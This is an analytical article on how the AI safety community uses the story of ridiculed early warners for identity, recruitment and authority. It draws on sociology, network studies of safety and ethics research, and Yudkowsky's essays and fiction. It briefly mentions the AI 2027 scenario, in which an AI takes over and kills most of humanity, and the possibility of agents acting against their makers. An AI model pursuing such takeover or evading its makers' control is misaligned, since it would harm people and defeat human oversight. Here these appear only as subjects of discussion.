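# Prophet narratives in AI safety: their role in identity, recruitment and authority

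## The story of the ridiculed warner and the uses made of it

In AI safety, the prophet narrative is the story that the people who first warned about dangerous AI were mocked or ignored, kept going, and turned out to be right. Members of the AI safety community, the overlapping groups of researchers, writers, funders and advocates who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, tell it about their own past. Outsiders tell it too, often while arguing over whom governments should listen to. The word "prophet" comes from sociology and does not imply that a warning is right or wrong. The story may help hold a group together whether the warning is sound or mistaken.

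### People and organisations

The central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer without a university degree who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety back to Yudkowsky and to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes MIRI as the largest and most established organisation working on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestseller whose title states their position, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A first-anniversary follow-up, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*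 (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), lists the book's admirers, from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and mentions that a congressman held it up in Congress.

LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, opened in 2009. The rationalist community formed around the essays and the forum. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, overlaps with this community and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, is another longtime donor.

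### The parts of the story

The full story has five parts: someone sees a danger early, others ridicule or ignore the warning, the warner persists, an event seems to confirm the warning, and the teller concludes that everyone should listen now. A vindication claim is a statement that a particular event shows the early warners were right. People often make one without telling the rest of the story.

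In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) fits all five into a few paragraphs. He credits the early insight to forecasters who looked at a graph of AI progress a decade ago and assumed that the line would keep rising. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a philosophy PhD and was working at a small nonprofit in 2021, when he wrote that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly. Bregman supplies some of the ridicule himself, since he used to think "what a waste of talent" when he met young researchers who had given their careers to the danger of rogue AI. Critics also dismissed *AI 2027*, the month-by-month scenario of an AI takeover on which Kokotajlo was lead author, as science fiction when it came out in April 2025. The warners kept making such predictions for ten years.

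Bregman then gives evidence that the warnings were right. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. The research group METR found that Anthropic, a rival developer, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that roughly 80 percent of the speed-up came from the AI itself. Bregman concludes that the world is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* timetable. He makes the case for listening to the warners at the start, where he presents a choice between reasonable-sounding experts who keep getting things wrong and insane-sounding ones who keep getting them right.

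Bregman was never one of the warners. He writes as a converted sceptic for readers who may still be sceptics, so the story has spread beyond the community it describes. His evidence is good but limited. Kokotajlo's forecasts about agents and chatbots came true, and he made them when few people expected such developments, but they are forecasts about what AI can do. In *AI 2027* an AI kills most of humanity in 2030, and nothing that happened in 2026 settles whether that part is right. The contrast between the two groups also relies heavily on one man from each, Kokotajlo and the technology critic Ed Zitron. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. A proper comparison would require checking all of each group's past predictions, including the failed ones that nobody now repeats.

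### Four uses

People do at least four things with this story, and a single telling can do several of them at once.

Telling the story can show that someone belongs, whether they know what it was like to raise the subject at a computer science conference in 2008 or have learned to talk as if they did. The story can also attract recruits because it is unfinished and newcomers can still become part of it. Those who join before the next confirming event can expect it to prove them right. When Yudkowsky and colleagues gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book on its anniversary, they asked readers to pass it on because "we need all hands on deck".

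The story can also support confidence, because if the experts laughed last time and were wrong, their disagreement today looks like a weaker reason for doubt. This reasoning conflicts with epistemic modesty, the view that you should usually defer to the balance of informed opinion over your own reasoning. The story can also support a claim to authority before funders, laboratories and governments, and Bregman uses it to make that claim on the warners' behalf.

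These uses sometimes conflict. Stories of being ridiculed help a group feel close, but they are awkward when the group wants ministers to take its advice. They also become harder to tell convincingly once the book is a bestseller and the donors are billionaires.

### Prophets and what becomes of them

Max Weber, the German sociologist, gave the standard account of how prophets hold authority. *The Sociology of Religion* defines a prophet as an individual bearer of charisma who proclaims a religious doctrine or divine commandment by virtue of a personal mission, whereas a priest has authority because he holds an office in a sacred tradition. Prophets appoint themselves, almost never come from the priesthood, and preach without regular fees. Yudkowsky fits this part of the account well, since he came from outside the universities and founded his own institute, which was funded by donations.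 But Weber excludes philosophers and social reformers, because a prophet in his sense announces a revealed truth. The AI warners offer arguments that anyone can inspect, so calling them prophets is an analogy. It is useful for questions about their standing, but it can mislead readers into thinking they ask for faith.

Weber's wider concept of charismatic authority is easier to apply in other settings. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he distinguishes authority based on law or tradition from charismatic authority, which rests on devotion to one person's exceptional qualities. Charismatic authority lasts only as long as followers recognise it, but the leader regards recognition as the duty of everyone who hears the call and faults those who ignore it. Followers look for a sign or proof, originally a miracle, and if none comes for long enough, the authority is likely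 to disappear.

In the prophet narrative, the confirming event serves as what Weber calls proof. The ridicule explains why recognition came so late and makes the delay the fault of the people who laughed. It also gives followers a reason to hold on through the years without proof, since they have learned from the story to expect disbelief.

Weber argued that pure charisma can exist only while a movement is starting. Followers want the community to last, and most eventually want a secure income and an ordinary family life too. Weber thought that the great majority would in the long run make their living from their calling, and that a movement in which they could not do so would fall apart. The leader's personal authority therefore passes into offices, rules, and training or tests for those who want to join, a process Weber called routinisation. Swatos's *Routinization* emphasises succession,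 because authority that depends on a bond between followers and one leader cannot directly survive the loss of that leader, and the group needs an orderly way of deciding who holds power next.

AI safety now has salaried researchers, fellowships and grant rounds, and most of the people in those jobs weren't there in the early years. If Weber is right, they should find the founders' story more useful, because it connects their ordinary jobs to a time when no such jobs existed. This prediction could fail, because as the field becomes a profession, its members might just as well grow embarrassed by the founders and stop mentioning them.

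### Shared identity and the boundary of expertise

Weber concentrates on the leader, so research on social movements is more useful for understanding everyone else. *Collective Identity and Social Movements*, a 2001 review by Francesca Polletta and James Jasper, defines collective identity as a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice or institution. Polletta and Jasper add that the shared status at its core may be imagined rather than experienced directly. A graduate who took up AI safety in 2024 and has met nothing but encouragement can therefore still feel that people laughed at "us". They also explain that sociologists wanted the concept because it helps account for people who join a cause even though they would share in any benefits without taking part.

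Polletta had earlier shown how a story can draw people into a movement. In 1960 Black students in the American South began sitting down at lunch counters that served only white customers, and the protest spread within weeks. The students said it had broken out spontaneously, like a fever, though churches and civil rights organisations had done much of the preparation. Polletta argued that the story of spontaneity nonetheless helped to make the student activist an identity that others could adopt, and so drew more students in. Neither the story's inaccuracy nor its success in spreading the protest had any bearing on whether segregation was wrong.

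Analysing the claim to authority requires a different concept, which Thomas Gieryn (1983) described in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Gieryn asked how scientists distinguish science from other activities in practice, rather than what its essence is. He used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists credit science with selected characteristics to set it apart from a rival activity when authority, money or independence is at stake. His first example is John Tyndall, who lectured for the Royal Institution in Victorian London and competed with the Church and engineers for public esteem. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when contrasting it with engineering, which had already proved its usefulness with steam engines. Gieryn argues that Tyndall chose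 each description for how well it justified the claim to authority or resources.

Critics who dismiss a warning about AI risk as science fiction are doing boundary work, because they are denying that the warner counts as an expert. Supporters who tell the prophet narrative respond with a different test of expertise, in which having seen the danger early counts for more than a doctorate or a list of publications. In a text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, MIRI is harsher, declaring that the laboratories and the research community are not approaching the problem "in an effective and serious way". Much of the ridicule in the story is therefore the critics' boundary work as supporters remember it.

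### Telling a story and having an effect

The story has an effect if it leads some people to believe, join, fund or decide differently than they would have after meeting the same facts and arguments without it. People repeating the story is not enough to show this. A first test for recruitment is whether people absorbed the story before they took the job, since it cannot have been their reason if they absorbed it afterwards. Evidence that the story confers authority would be officials or grant-makers citing the early warnings as a reason for their decisions, preferably before a dramatic advance in AI gave them a different kind of reason. An experiment could isolate the effect on confidence by giving two groups of readers the same argument and including the ridicule and vindication for only one group.

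Most of the available evidence is weaker than that. The community's own texts are plentiful and show exactly what people said and when, but inferring effects from them is risky. To examine how stories about AI risk shape governance, Oldenburg and Papyshev closely read three manifesto-like texts, from MIRI, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and from DAIR, an institute concerned with AI's present harms. Such a reading can reveal the assumptions in each text, but it cannot show that a regulator acted on any of it, and they claim only that these narratives have the potential to reach policy-making.

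Ethnography records how people use stories among themselves, but only in a limited number of places. One example is the 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises. Surveys reach more people but usually miss those who heard the story and did not join. Personal testimony is vivid, but people who join a movement tend to learn from it how to describe their own joining.

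Hearing transcripts, grant announcements and other public records show whom institutions listened to, and sometimes the official reason, but seldom whether the story of the ridiculed warner or something else explains it. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that roughly a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI are AI safety people. The estimate, if right, is evidence that they have standing, but it doesn't show how they gained it. Ahmed points to philanthropic money that places journalists in major newsrooms, and progress in AI would surely have brought the warners some attention whatever story anyone told about them.

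### Use and truth

Weber deliberately left merit out of his definition of charismatic leaders and considered only how their followers regard them. He listed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, whom he suspected may have been a sophisticated swindler, alongside the most revered heroes and saviours. The same restraint applies to the prophet narrative. Even if it binds the AI safety community together, fills its fellowships and impresses its donors, that does not show whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control. Rejecting the warning on those grounds would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from or whom it serves while ignoring the reasons for it.

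The opposite mistake is to treat the story as proof. Weber gives the example of Isaiah, who insisted that Jerusalem would not fall to the Assyrians if its king stood firm. The city survived, which Weber calls a historical accident, but he says it still gave the prophets and their god a permanent and unshakeable position. Persistence in the face of scorn is no better evidence of being right. The phrenologists of Edinburgh, another of Gieryn's cases, kept reading character from the shape of the skull while anatomists correctly told them it was not science.

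A little probability makes the point exact. Let W stand for "the warning is true" and S for "the community tells this story about itself". Hearing the story should change the odds on W by the following rule:

odds of W after hearing S = odds of W before × P(S if W is true) / P(S if W is false)

A group that feels ignored will tell the story of a ridiculed warner about as readily whether the warning is true or false, so the story barely changes the odds that the warning is true. Events within the story need to be assessed separately. The arrival of AI agents that browse the web was much more likely if forecasters like Kokotajlo understood the pace of AI progress than if they did not, so it is evidence that they did. It is weaker evidence that such agents will one day act against their makers, since plenty of people who expected capable agents also expected to keep them under control. Whether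 a correct early warning earns the warner trust on other questions is a separate issue.

Sceptics have their own version of the story. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says his doubts about forecasts of imminent human-level AI were once a minority view but no longer are, and he regrets not having spoken up sooner. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the warners' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock mostly means that they failed to foresee how the politicians in power would behave once they had the technology. His claim doesn't hold for predictions about AI capabilities, as Kokotajlo's forecasts show. Marcus and Bregman each describe an unpopular judgment that events later confirmed, but they draw opposite conclusions about whom to believe.

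If people hold a belief partly because it brings them friends and a career, the agreement of a thousand of them is weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments. The same is true of employees of AI companies whose shares depend on the product seeming safe, and of critics whose readers pay for scorn. This is the only way the uses of a belief affect how much weight to give it, and the arguments still have to be answered one by one.

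## How being dismissed became a mark of membership, from 2000

When Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000, few people worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and hardly anyone outside their circle took the subject seriously. Few others joined them for almost ten years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article published in Transformer around the end of 2025. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Towards the end of that period, Yudkowsky wrote several essays about what it is like to hold an opinion that almost nobody shares. In each, he treated dissent as valuable but warned readers against valuing it too much.

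### Three essays on dissent

In an essay on lonely dissent, posted on 28 December 2007, Yudkowsky began with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Asch put one real subject in a room with actors who all gave the same plainly wrong answer about the length of some lines, and many subjects went along with them. Subjects conformed far less when one other person gave the right answer. Yudkowsky concluded that joining a rebellion is fairly easy but starting one is very hard. He compared joining to wearing black to school, which everyone recognises as rebellion, and starting one to wearing a clown suit. He wrote that people turn away from someone with a truly strange idea because they find the person weird, not because they hate them. His example was cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

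A reader with an unpopular opinion could easily take this as a compliment and see other people's blank looks as a sign of their own unusual courage. Yudkowsky tried to prevent that. He wrote that dissent is among the most commonly faked qualities, that most of the difficulty in having a new true idea is in the "true" part, and that nobody becomes a scientific revolutionary by imitating one. He counted himself among the few real iconoclasts, but he called the trait a bias he had to correct for, because other people usually have reasons for what they think.

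His comparison is awkward for the essay's admirers. Anyone who agreed with his writing already had company, so by his own standard they were only wearing black. A reader in Brazil commented that it had taken seven years, and the persuasion of about nine friends, to feel comfortable enough to sign up for cryonics.

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, from 12 December 2007, that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless its members constantly work against it. He began with a news report alleging that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning critics and had expelled a productive editor as a suspected spy. He thought ordinary human nature was enough to explain such behaviour, and he compared the drift to a house warming up after someone switches off the air conditioning. He argued that it also affects good causes and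 groups devoted to reason, such as the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. He also warned that people who laugh at cult victims won't make the effort needed to avoid becoming like them.

One commenter suggested that a group that claims to stand for rationality at least opens itself to criticism it cannot dismiss. Another replied that the group could redefine rationality to exclude the critic's methods. The worry has persisted, and several people told Asterisk, for its article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, that Yudkowsky's essays supply the raw material for a cult. The magazine says he has little interest in running one, since he spends time with people who disagree with him and has stayed out of community building. It attributes much of the trouble to readers who come looking for an authority they can trust.

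In a 2009 LessWrong post, *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky asked how to tell good dissenters from bad ones. He guessed that people who hold one contrarian view tend to hold others. For example, someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center would be more likely to believe in homeopathy. Among these people he expected to find a smaller cluster who dissent because they have thought carefully and judged correctly which experts to distrust.

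He proposed locating the cluster by polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of disputed claims, using a few answers he considered certain as anchors. Two of these were atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. The third was that philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness, are impossible. If people who gave all three answers also leaned towards some fringe claim, he would look into it more seriously.

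This turns a set of unpopular opinions into a test of good judgment. One commenter objected that it would encourage people to profess those opinions in order to look rational. Another asked why someone who could not follow the mathematics of quantum physics shouldn't simply rely on a poll of physicists. Another problem is that the anchors were Yudkowsky's own views, so the test would find people who agreed with him. They would be the correct contrarians only if he was right about all three.

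He qualified this too, writing that most of the world's correct knowledge is not contrarian and that people should examine the arguments first. He thought the best outside sign that dissenters are right is that the experts have ignored their own experimental evidence for decades. He noted that he could not make this complaint about AI, so the sign did not support his own cause.

Scott Alexander, another early LessWrong writer, made the related point in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010) that defending a counterintuitive position can signal high intelligence, but not reliably, because others can repeat the position once one clever person has thought of it. Yudkowsky returned to the subject of trusting your own judgment over that of experts in "Hero Licensing" (2017). It is hard to know whether readers of the early essays absorbed the praise of dissent or the warnings about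 it, but the warnings were prominent enough that a member who treated ridicule as proof of being right was going against what Yudkowsky had written.

### Petrov Day and the Solstice

The rationalist community also has two annual rituals about people who have to act without help. One is Petrov Day, on 26 September. On that date in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre when its computers reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. In 2007, Yudkowsky suggested that people mark the date. At small gatherings, participants light candles and take turns reading aloud from a booklet about human progress, war and the invention of nuclear weapons, which ends with Petrov's decision.

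LessWrong has its own version of Petrov Day, in which administrators have given selected members codes that can take down the site's front page for everyone. The members honour Petrov by not using them. In 2020 one member entered a code after a hoaxer posing as an administrator asked them to.

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong member in New York, organised the local community's first Solstice celebration in December 2011, and groups in other cities later copied it. People sing together and listen to speeches while the organisers gradually put out the lights. At the darkest point someone usually speaks about death, or about the chance that humanity will fail with nobody to rescue it. Then the lights come back and the songs turn to what people might still achieve.

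Neither ritual directly enacts the prophet narrative. Petrov disbelieved a warning rather than giving one, and the day honours his willingness to trust his own judgment over the official system. The Solstice is about the absence of a rescuer rather than mockery. But both let people who joined late feel the loneliness of the early members while among friends. This fits Polletta and Jasper's point that a group can share a status its members have only imagined.

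Within weeks of the first Solstice, Arnold published a post on the value and danger of ritual, with a link to Yudkowsky's essay on cults.

### What researchers found when they studied the group

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Ahmed had earlier presented the work in progress at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix in an interview for the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) about seeing the same close-knit group of people at AI events for years and wondering what would happen when so much money reached them.

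The researchers used ethnographic methods and focused on four sites where the community both recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice (counted as one site), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read the forums, take a job that a career adviser recommends, and then post research on the same forums for the next student to read. The researchers concluded that practices like these had merged several overlapping groups into a single "epistemic community", meaning one that shares values and methods of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas reach people who have never visited the forums.

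In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many people she had met were looking for somewhere to discuss the subject without stigma and be taken seriously. Some wore effective altruism merchandise while saying that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. She also described a "hero narrative", in which people doing fairly ordinary technical work for a company talk about how history will remember them.

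Her account of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, shows another way in which being ignored became attractive. Its advisers rank causes by importance, tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them), so outsiders' lack of interest in AI safety counted in its favour. The reasoning is sound enough for someone choosing a career, since an extra researcher usually achieves more where few others are working. It also means that the appeal should fade as more people join the field, and Ahmed pointed out that AI safety could no longer be called neglected.

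The researchers chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than a field like academic philosophy. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue, told Hendrix that its contributors had reviewed one another's papers. She also said that "AI ethics community" might be the right label for the circle the papers came from. That community has a long-running quarrel with AI safety, so the reviewers were probably more sympathetic to criticism of the field than randomly chosen scholars would have been, though neither of these limits makes the findings wrong.

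A second study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measured that quarrel. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in that person's papers. They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

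Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of links in the network that join two people in the same category, which was 83.1 percent overall. Safety researchers had 73.5 percent of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2 percent of theirs with others in ethics. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, overall homophily rose to 90.7 percent, so a fairly small number of people connect the two fields. A chain of at most five co-authorships linked only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random across the same network.

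Other results are less stark. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were classed as mixed, although a single keyword from the other side was enough to be classed that way. The best-connected 1 percent of authors sat on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the network's overall structure rather than the split between safety and ethics.

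The two studies agree that AI safety researchers mostly work with one another, but they don't show that a story about ridicule is the reason. Ethics researchers are nearly as inward-looking, even though it doesn't matter to them whether people ridiculed Yudkowsky. Roytburg and Miller point to substantive disagreements. Ethics researchers often argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, while engineers complain that demands for justice are hard to build into a system. Separate conferences and funders would also keep people apart. The network data also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the AI safety community publishes, and many of the researchers it classes as working on safety may be ordinary computer scientists who have never heard the story.

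### Having been there early

In 2026 David Krueger, who by then had a secure job as an AI professor at the University of Montreal, published recollections, in instalments, of the years when safety researchers were dismissed. When Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, began to speak publicly about the danger of AI in 2013, Krueger hoped this would end the claim that no serious researcher was worried. But Krueger's colleagues wrote Russell off as a specialist in an outdated kind of AI. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in machine learning, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

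From about 2016, Krueger met more politeness than mockery. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would call that cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like someone in a cult. Yudkowsky had described a very similar reaction in 2007, when he wrote that people would not hate the dissenter but would simply turn away.

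Academics remember it in similar terms. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that they felt the suspicion you have about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". So the dismissal was real, at least in university departments. But Krueger's own chronology shows that the people warning about AI had famous allies years before ChatGPT. Stephen Hawking signed a public warning in April 2014, and Bill Gates supplied a quote for the cover of Bostrom's book.

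One LessWrong writer complained in a post that everyone was now waking up to AI risk and that people who had worried about it for the past five years would get little thanks. The writer called this feeling ugly and did not endorse it, but still wanted a pat on the back. Several members replied with thanks. One, who had been concerned since about 1999, said that being early brought no acclaim and that the real reward was a life among friends who cared about the same things. This person also admitted that their effect on the world might have been zero or even negative. Another commenter was less sympathetic and said that spreading a message takes skill as well as effort.

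The most useful evidence in the thread is a reply from a newcomer, who wrote that the cause had gained a lot of credibility because some people were worried before ChatGPT. The newcomer also thanked those who had kept talking despite the ridicule. Someone who held the belief when it brought no money or prestige cannot have adopted it to gain either, so an early start is decent evidence of sincerity. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, and one comment is not enough to tell how many others the story persuaded.

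*What just happened?*, an essay on the alignment field, gives similar credit to seniority. It says that alignment researchers, especially those from the early days, consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of comparable size. It also argues that there is no longer any widely used definition of "alignment research" under which the work is robustly good for the world.

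### The argument over insularity

People who join AI safety now enter a crowded field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is close to Harvard's, according to Transformer. As a result, people in the field now disagree about habits that suited it when it was a handful of outcasts.

The magazine complains that funders, researchers, friends and couples live and work in the same few buildings, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so mistaken ideas can go unchallenged. Linguists and computer scientists who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep rediscovering existing methods. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, explained that hiring people he knows is attractive because he doesn't have to vet a stranger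 from the internet. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher needs the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that a professional job in alignment is not enough. This membership test rewards familiarity with the group more than a history of being laughed at.

A small pilot study suggests that outsiders rarely check alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their own limitations, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a group that cannot tolerate doubt.

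Many insiders share the complaint. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 prominent people in the field a standard list of questions, and they named insularity as one of the field's most common mistakes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, describes the exclusion of the public as deliberate. Early members thought a small number of very clever people could solve the problem, and they feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology. The magazine concedes that this fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

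Outsiders who join can find it hard to fit in. John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, took up the cause after reading an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him to run public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him saying that people should burn down the AI laboratories. Any organisation would have had reason to worry about that remark, so the episode is poor evidence of snobbery towards outsiders. More generally, Sherman advises that ordinary people should carry the message in their own towns, rather than "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement at all. He thinks the community's best asset is its credibility as a source of expertise, and that a broad coalition would eventually drop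 the prevention of extinction from its demands.

Defenders of the separate institutions say there was nowhere else to go. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and federal funding agencies still have little interest in it. Universities are also slow and short of computing power. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. People who expected a catastrophe within a few years could not reasonably wait for hostile academics to change their minds, so forums, private grants and independent institutes were a sensible response.

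This explains how the institutions began better than it explains why they remain so separate. Russell opened a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. When Krueger wrote in 2023 about why researchers outside universities did not publish in the usual places, he listed the three reasons they tended to give him: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write that sort of paper, and they were too busy. Rejection by academics was not on the list, which suggests that by then the separation owed much to habit and convenience, and less to ridicule than it once had.

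## Fiction and essays as a way into the field, from 2010

Many of the people who joined this small, separate community after 2010 first met its ideas in Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length work of Harry Potter fan fiction. He published the first chapter online on 28 February 2010 and the last on 14 March 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The book was free to read and runs to about 2,000 printed pages.

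### The novel

In J. K. Rowling's original, Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who despise him, but in Yudkowsky's version his aunt has married an Oxford professor, and the couple raise him on science and science fiction. When he learns at eleven that magic is real, he wants to know how it works, and at Hogwarts, the school for wizards, he runs experiments on spells with his classmate Hermione Granger. His favourite teacher, the brilliant and cynical Professor Quirrell, turns out to be the villain, Voldemort. After a troll kills Hermione, Harry refuses to accept that her death is final and eventually brings her back.

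Harry is an outsider among wizards and cleverer than most of the adults, and he notices absurdities that they stopped seeing long ago. Yudkowsky also makes him arrogant and has him suffer for it, above all through his trust in Quirrell. The book accustoms readers to the idea that a young person who thinks carefully may see what respected institutions have missed, but it is not a prophet narrative, because no character gives an early warning that events prove right. It also popularised the phrase "heroic responsibility", which became an ideal in the community.

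AI hardly appears in the plot of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Voldemort, frightened by a prophecy, forces Harry to swear a magically binding vow not to destroy the world, and a few other scenes contain jokes for readers who already know Yudkowsky's work on AI. But Yudkowsky published the novel under the pen name "Less Wrong", and readers who looked up the name found the forum and his essays, which contained the arguments about AI risk.

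Yudkowsky wrote the novel so that readers could solve its mysteries before the characters did, and for five years they compared theories online between chapters. In early 2015 he stopped the story with Harry surrounded by armed enemies and gave readers sixty hours to find a way out. He said they would get a shorter and sadder ending if they failed. Readers found a solution, and by then many had spent years practising the kind of argument people had on LessWrong.

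### The sparrows and the oiled birds

Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a much shorter story. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, decides life would be easier with an owl to help. A fretful, one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle says they should first learn how to tame owls. The flock's elder replies that finding an owl egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait, and most of the birds fly off to search. The two or three who stay behind find it very difficult to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on, and they fear the others will bring back an egg before they succeed. Bostrom leaves the story there and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

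The fable follows the prophet narrative but lacks its last two parts, because no event has yet shown who was right. A reader can therefore imagine joining the birds who stayed behind. Bostrom makes a fairly modest request of such a reader, which is to work on controlling advanced AI before anyone has built it. The fable does not give a reason to believe in the danger. Readers already know that owls eat sparrows, but Bostrom needed the rest of the book to argue that a highly intelligent machine might be dangerous to people.

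Nate Soares's essay "On Caring", which he posted in 2014 while working as a researcher at MIRI, starts from the fact that people cannot feel the size of large numbers. In one well-known survey, people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil. Soares asks the reader to picture a single oil-covered bird, consider how much effort they would willingly spend on cleaning it, and multiply that effort by the number of birds. Doing the same for poverty, disease and threats to humanity's survival soon calls for more effort than anyone can give. The essay says little about AI and doesn't feature anyone whose warnings are ignored.

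Soares concludes that people should act on the result of the multiplication without waiting for their feelings to match it. He asks for much more than Bostrom does, because his request has no natural stopping point. His essay also shows that the prophet narrative was only one of several appeals a newcomer might meet. A person who took up AI safety because of "On Caring" was moved by a belief about the scale of the problem, and might not have cared who had laughed at Yudkowsky.

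### What absorption does to a reader

Psychologists Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories might change minds through "transportation", a state in which a reader's attention, imagination and emotion all concentrate on the story. They suggested that a transported reader has less attention left for facts that contradict the story, experiences its events a little as if they were real, and becomes attached to its characters.

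They built a 15-item questionnaire to measure it, with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". In their first experiment, 97 undergraduates read a nine-page account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Half read a version laid out like a newspaper report, and half read one presented as a short story. The students then answered questions about things the story implied but never stated, such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised.

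The half of readers who were more absorbed in the story thought violence was more common, scoring 11.35 on an index made from two eight-option questions, compared with 10.26 for the other half. They were also somewhat more inclined to restrict patients' freedom, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Labelling the story as fact or fiction did not affect how absorbed readers were and barely affected what they believed afterwards.

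People who already fear violence might get more absorbed in a murder story, which could explain this correlation. To test this, Green and Brock asked 50 students for their opinions five to nine weeks before giving them the story. These earlier opinions did not predict who became absorbed. In a later experiment with 258 people, they reduced absorption by changing the reading instructions, and beliefs that agreed with the story weakened too. This is reasonably good evidence that absorption in a story affects beliefs, at least for small shifts of opinion.

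Green and Brock's theory fits Yudkowsky's novel imperfectly. They contrast absorption with critical scrutiny, and in a second experiment they found that absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in a story. Yudkowsky's readers were looking for clues and errors, so they may have scrutinised the text more than the theory assumes. The students in Green and Brock's experiments also read what they were given, whereas the novel's readers chose it and kept reading it for months.

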